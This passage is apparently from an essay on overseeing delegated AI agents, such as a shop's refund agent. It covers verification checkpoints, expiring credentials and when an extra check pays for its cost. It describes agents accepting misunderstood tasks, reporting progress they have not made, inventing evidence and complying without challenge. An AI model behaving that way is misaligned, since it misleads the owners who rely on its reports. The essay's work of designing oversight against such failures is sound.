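Someone has to be responsible for noticing and fixing silent failures. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. They argue that the amount of oversight should depend on the task, particularly on how easily someone can verify the result and how easily they can undo it.

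Refunds are easy to verify but hard to reverse, since the shop would have to ask customers to give money back. A check at the end would find a systematic mistake only after the agent had made it 40 times. The shop could instead check the first five refunds before letting the agent issue the other 35. One check at the end is enough for an email draft, which a person can discard.

Tomašev and colleagues also raise a problem with the first step of the sequence. Agents tend to comply with instructions, so they may not refuse or challenge a request when they should. If an agent accepts every request, its acceptance gives the owner no more information than a status field that always contains "success". The shop could test for this by occasionally asking the agent to refund an order that doesn't exist.

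The problem grows when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a chain may pass a request along without considering whether it makes sense. Reports of failure can also get lost on the way back. If a report must go through three agents and each forwards it 90% of the time, only about 73% of failures reach the owner. The agent at the top should therefore forward the original evidence, not its own summary of what the others reported. The owner's harness can bypass the chain by checking the payment company's records directly.

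*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a technical way to tie each agent to a responsible person. The person issues the agent a digital credential that can't be forged and that lists what the agent may do and for how long. The credential expires automatically, but the person can revoke it earlier.

Putting an expiry time on an agent's credential would make it much safer to treat a missed deadline as failure. If the refund agent's credential expired at 10:00, a slow agent could not start another refund at 10:05, when its replacement might already be at work. This is a stronger safeguard than a request to cancel, which the agent's server may ignore. It works only if the payment company checks the credential on every request. Even then, a refund the company accepted at 9:59 could still be in progress after the credential expires. The credential also shows only who authorised the work, so it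 can't be used to confirm that the work was done.

Both proposals describe designs rather than systems in use. They assign responsibility clearly, which might have helped at FirstEnergy or in the Houston clinics, where people assumed that someone else was responsible for a problem. But naming an owner doesn't help if that person receives no warning.

### More messages and false acknowledgements

The sequence produces at least four messages for a job that might otherwise have produced none, but a program can read nearly all of them. This matters because people already ignore many of the messages they get, as doctors with 150 alerts a day do. The shop's harness would compare the acceptance with the request, track the deadlines and run the check. The owner would receive one message at the end: "37 of 40 refunds confirmed, 3 need attention."

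On a day without problems, the owner could get a single short summary of all the agents' work, including the number of tasks checked. That number would help the owner spot empty checks like the 67 in Wu's audit. If the summary doesn't arrive, the owner knows to treat the silence as a possible failure and investigate.

False acknowledgements are a more serious problem. An agent can accept a task it has misunderstood, report progress it hasn't made and attach evidence it has invented. More messages from the same agent may make its owner too confident, because four consistent messages look like better evidence than one even when they all rest on the same mistake.

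The sequence therefore uses the agent's messages mainly to find problems early. If the shop asked for 40 refunds and the agent reports 41, there has been a mistake. A report of 40 doesn't confirm that the refunds were made, because the agent may only be repeating the number it was given. Where possible, the harness should also count progress from the payment company's records.

A check by a second model is less independent than it looks if that model reads the first one's report or tends to make the same errors. When an agent issues refunds, code that queries the payment company has different weaknesses, and its owner can test it by submitting a refund that is certain to fail. Some tasks, such as summarizing a long contract, have no such record to query. For that summary, the best available check may be for a person to read a sample of the clauses.

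### When an extra check is worth its cost

Checks cost money, computing time or someone's attention. As before, f is the share of tasks that fail and d the chance that the owner hears of a failure. Let L be the additional loss when a failure goes undetected. Without an extra check, undetected failures cost an average of f(1 − d)L per task. If the check raises d to d′ and costs C per task, the average becomes f(1 − d′)L + C. The check therefore pays when

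C < f × (d′ − d) × L

Suppose 5% of tasks fail, an undetected failure costs $200, and the check raises the chance of detecting a failure from 0.5 to 0.9. In a thousand tasks, 50 fail, and the check reduces the number that go unnoticed from 25 to five. That saves $4,000, so the check is worth up to $4 per task (0.05 × 0.4 × $200).

False alarms reduce that figure. If the check wrongly flags 2% of successful tasks and each flag takes $10 of someone's time to investigate, false alarms cost 0.95 × 0.02 × $10, or 19 cents per task. The owner should then pay no more than $3.81 per task for the check.

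A further check is usually worth less because fewer failures remain for it to find. Raising detection from 0.9 to 0.95 in the same example is worth only 50 cents. A second check that makes the same mistakes as the first would hardly raise d, however good it is by itself.

If 7.5% of refunds fail, as three of the 40 did, and each unnoticed failure costs $25 in complaints and bank fees, a check that raises detection from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth up to 75 cents per refund. An automatic query costs far less, but a two-minute check by an employee who earns $30 an hour costs $1. Checking every refund by hand therefore isn't worthwhile, and it would be worth even less once the automatic check is running.

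Owners rarely know f, since unnoticed failures don't appear in their records. But they may only need to know whether it is high enough for a check to pay for itself. With the original figures for detection and loss, a $1 check does so if more than 1.25% of tasks fail (1 / (0.4 × 200)). An owner could thoroughly examine a random sample of 240 finished tasks. If the true rate were 1.25%, the chance of finding no failures would be only about 5%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the check isn't needed.

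The rule uses average losses, which is reasonable for a shop that makes thousands of small refunds. A firm that could go bankrupt after one undetected failure should pay more for a check than the amount the rule gives. Tomašev and colleagues note that for critical work, the cost of monitoring an agent may make a person cheaper to use.

By the same rule, silence is good enough for some work. If one task in a thousand fails and an undetected failure costs $5, then raising detection from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth a fifth of a cent per task. An owner whose agent sorts holiday photographs into folders can reasonably ask to hear only about problems.
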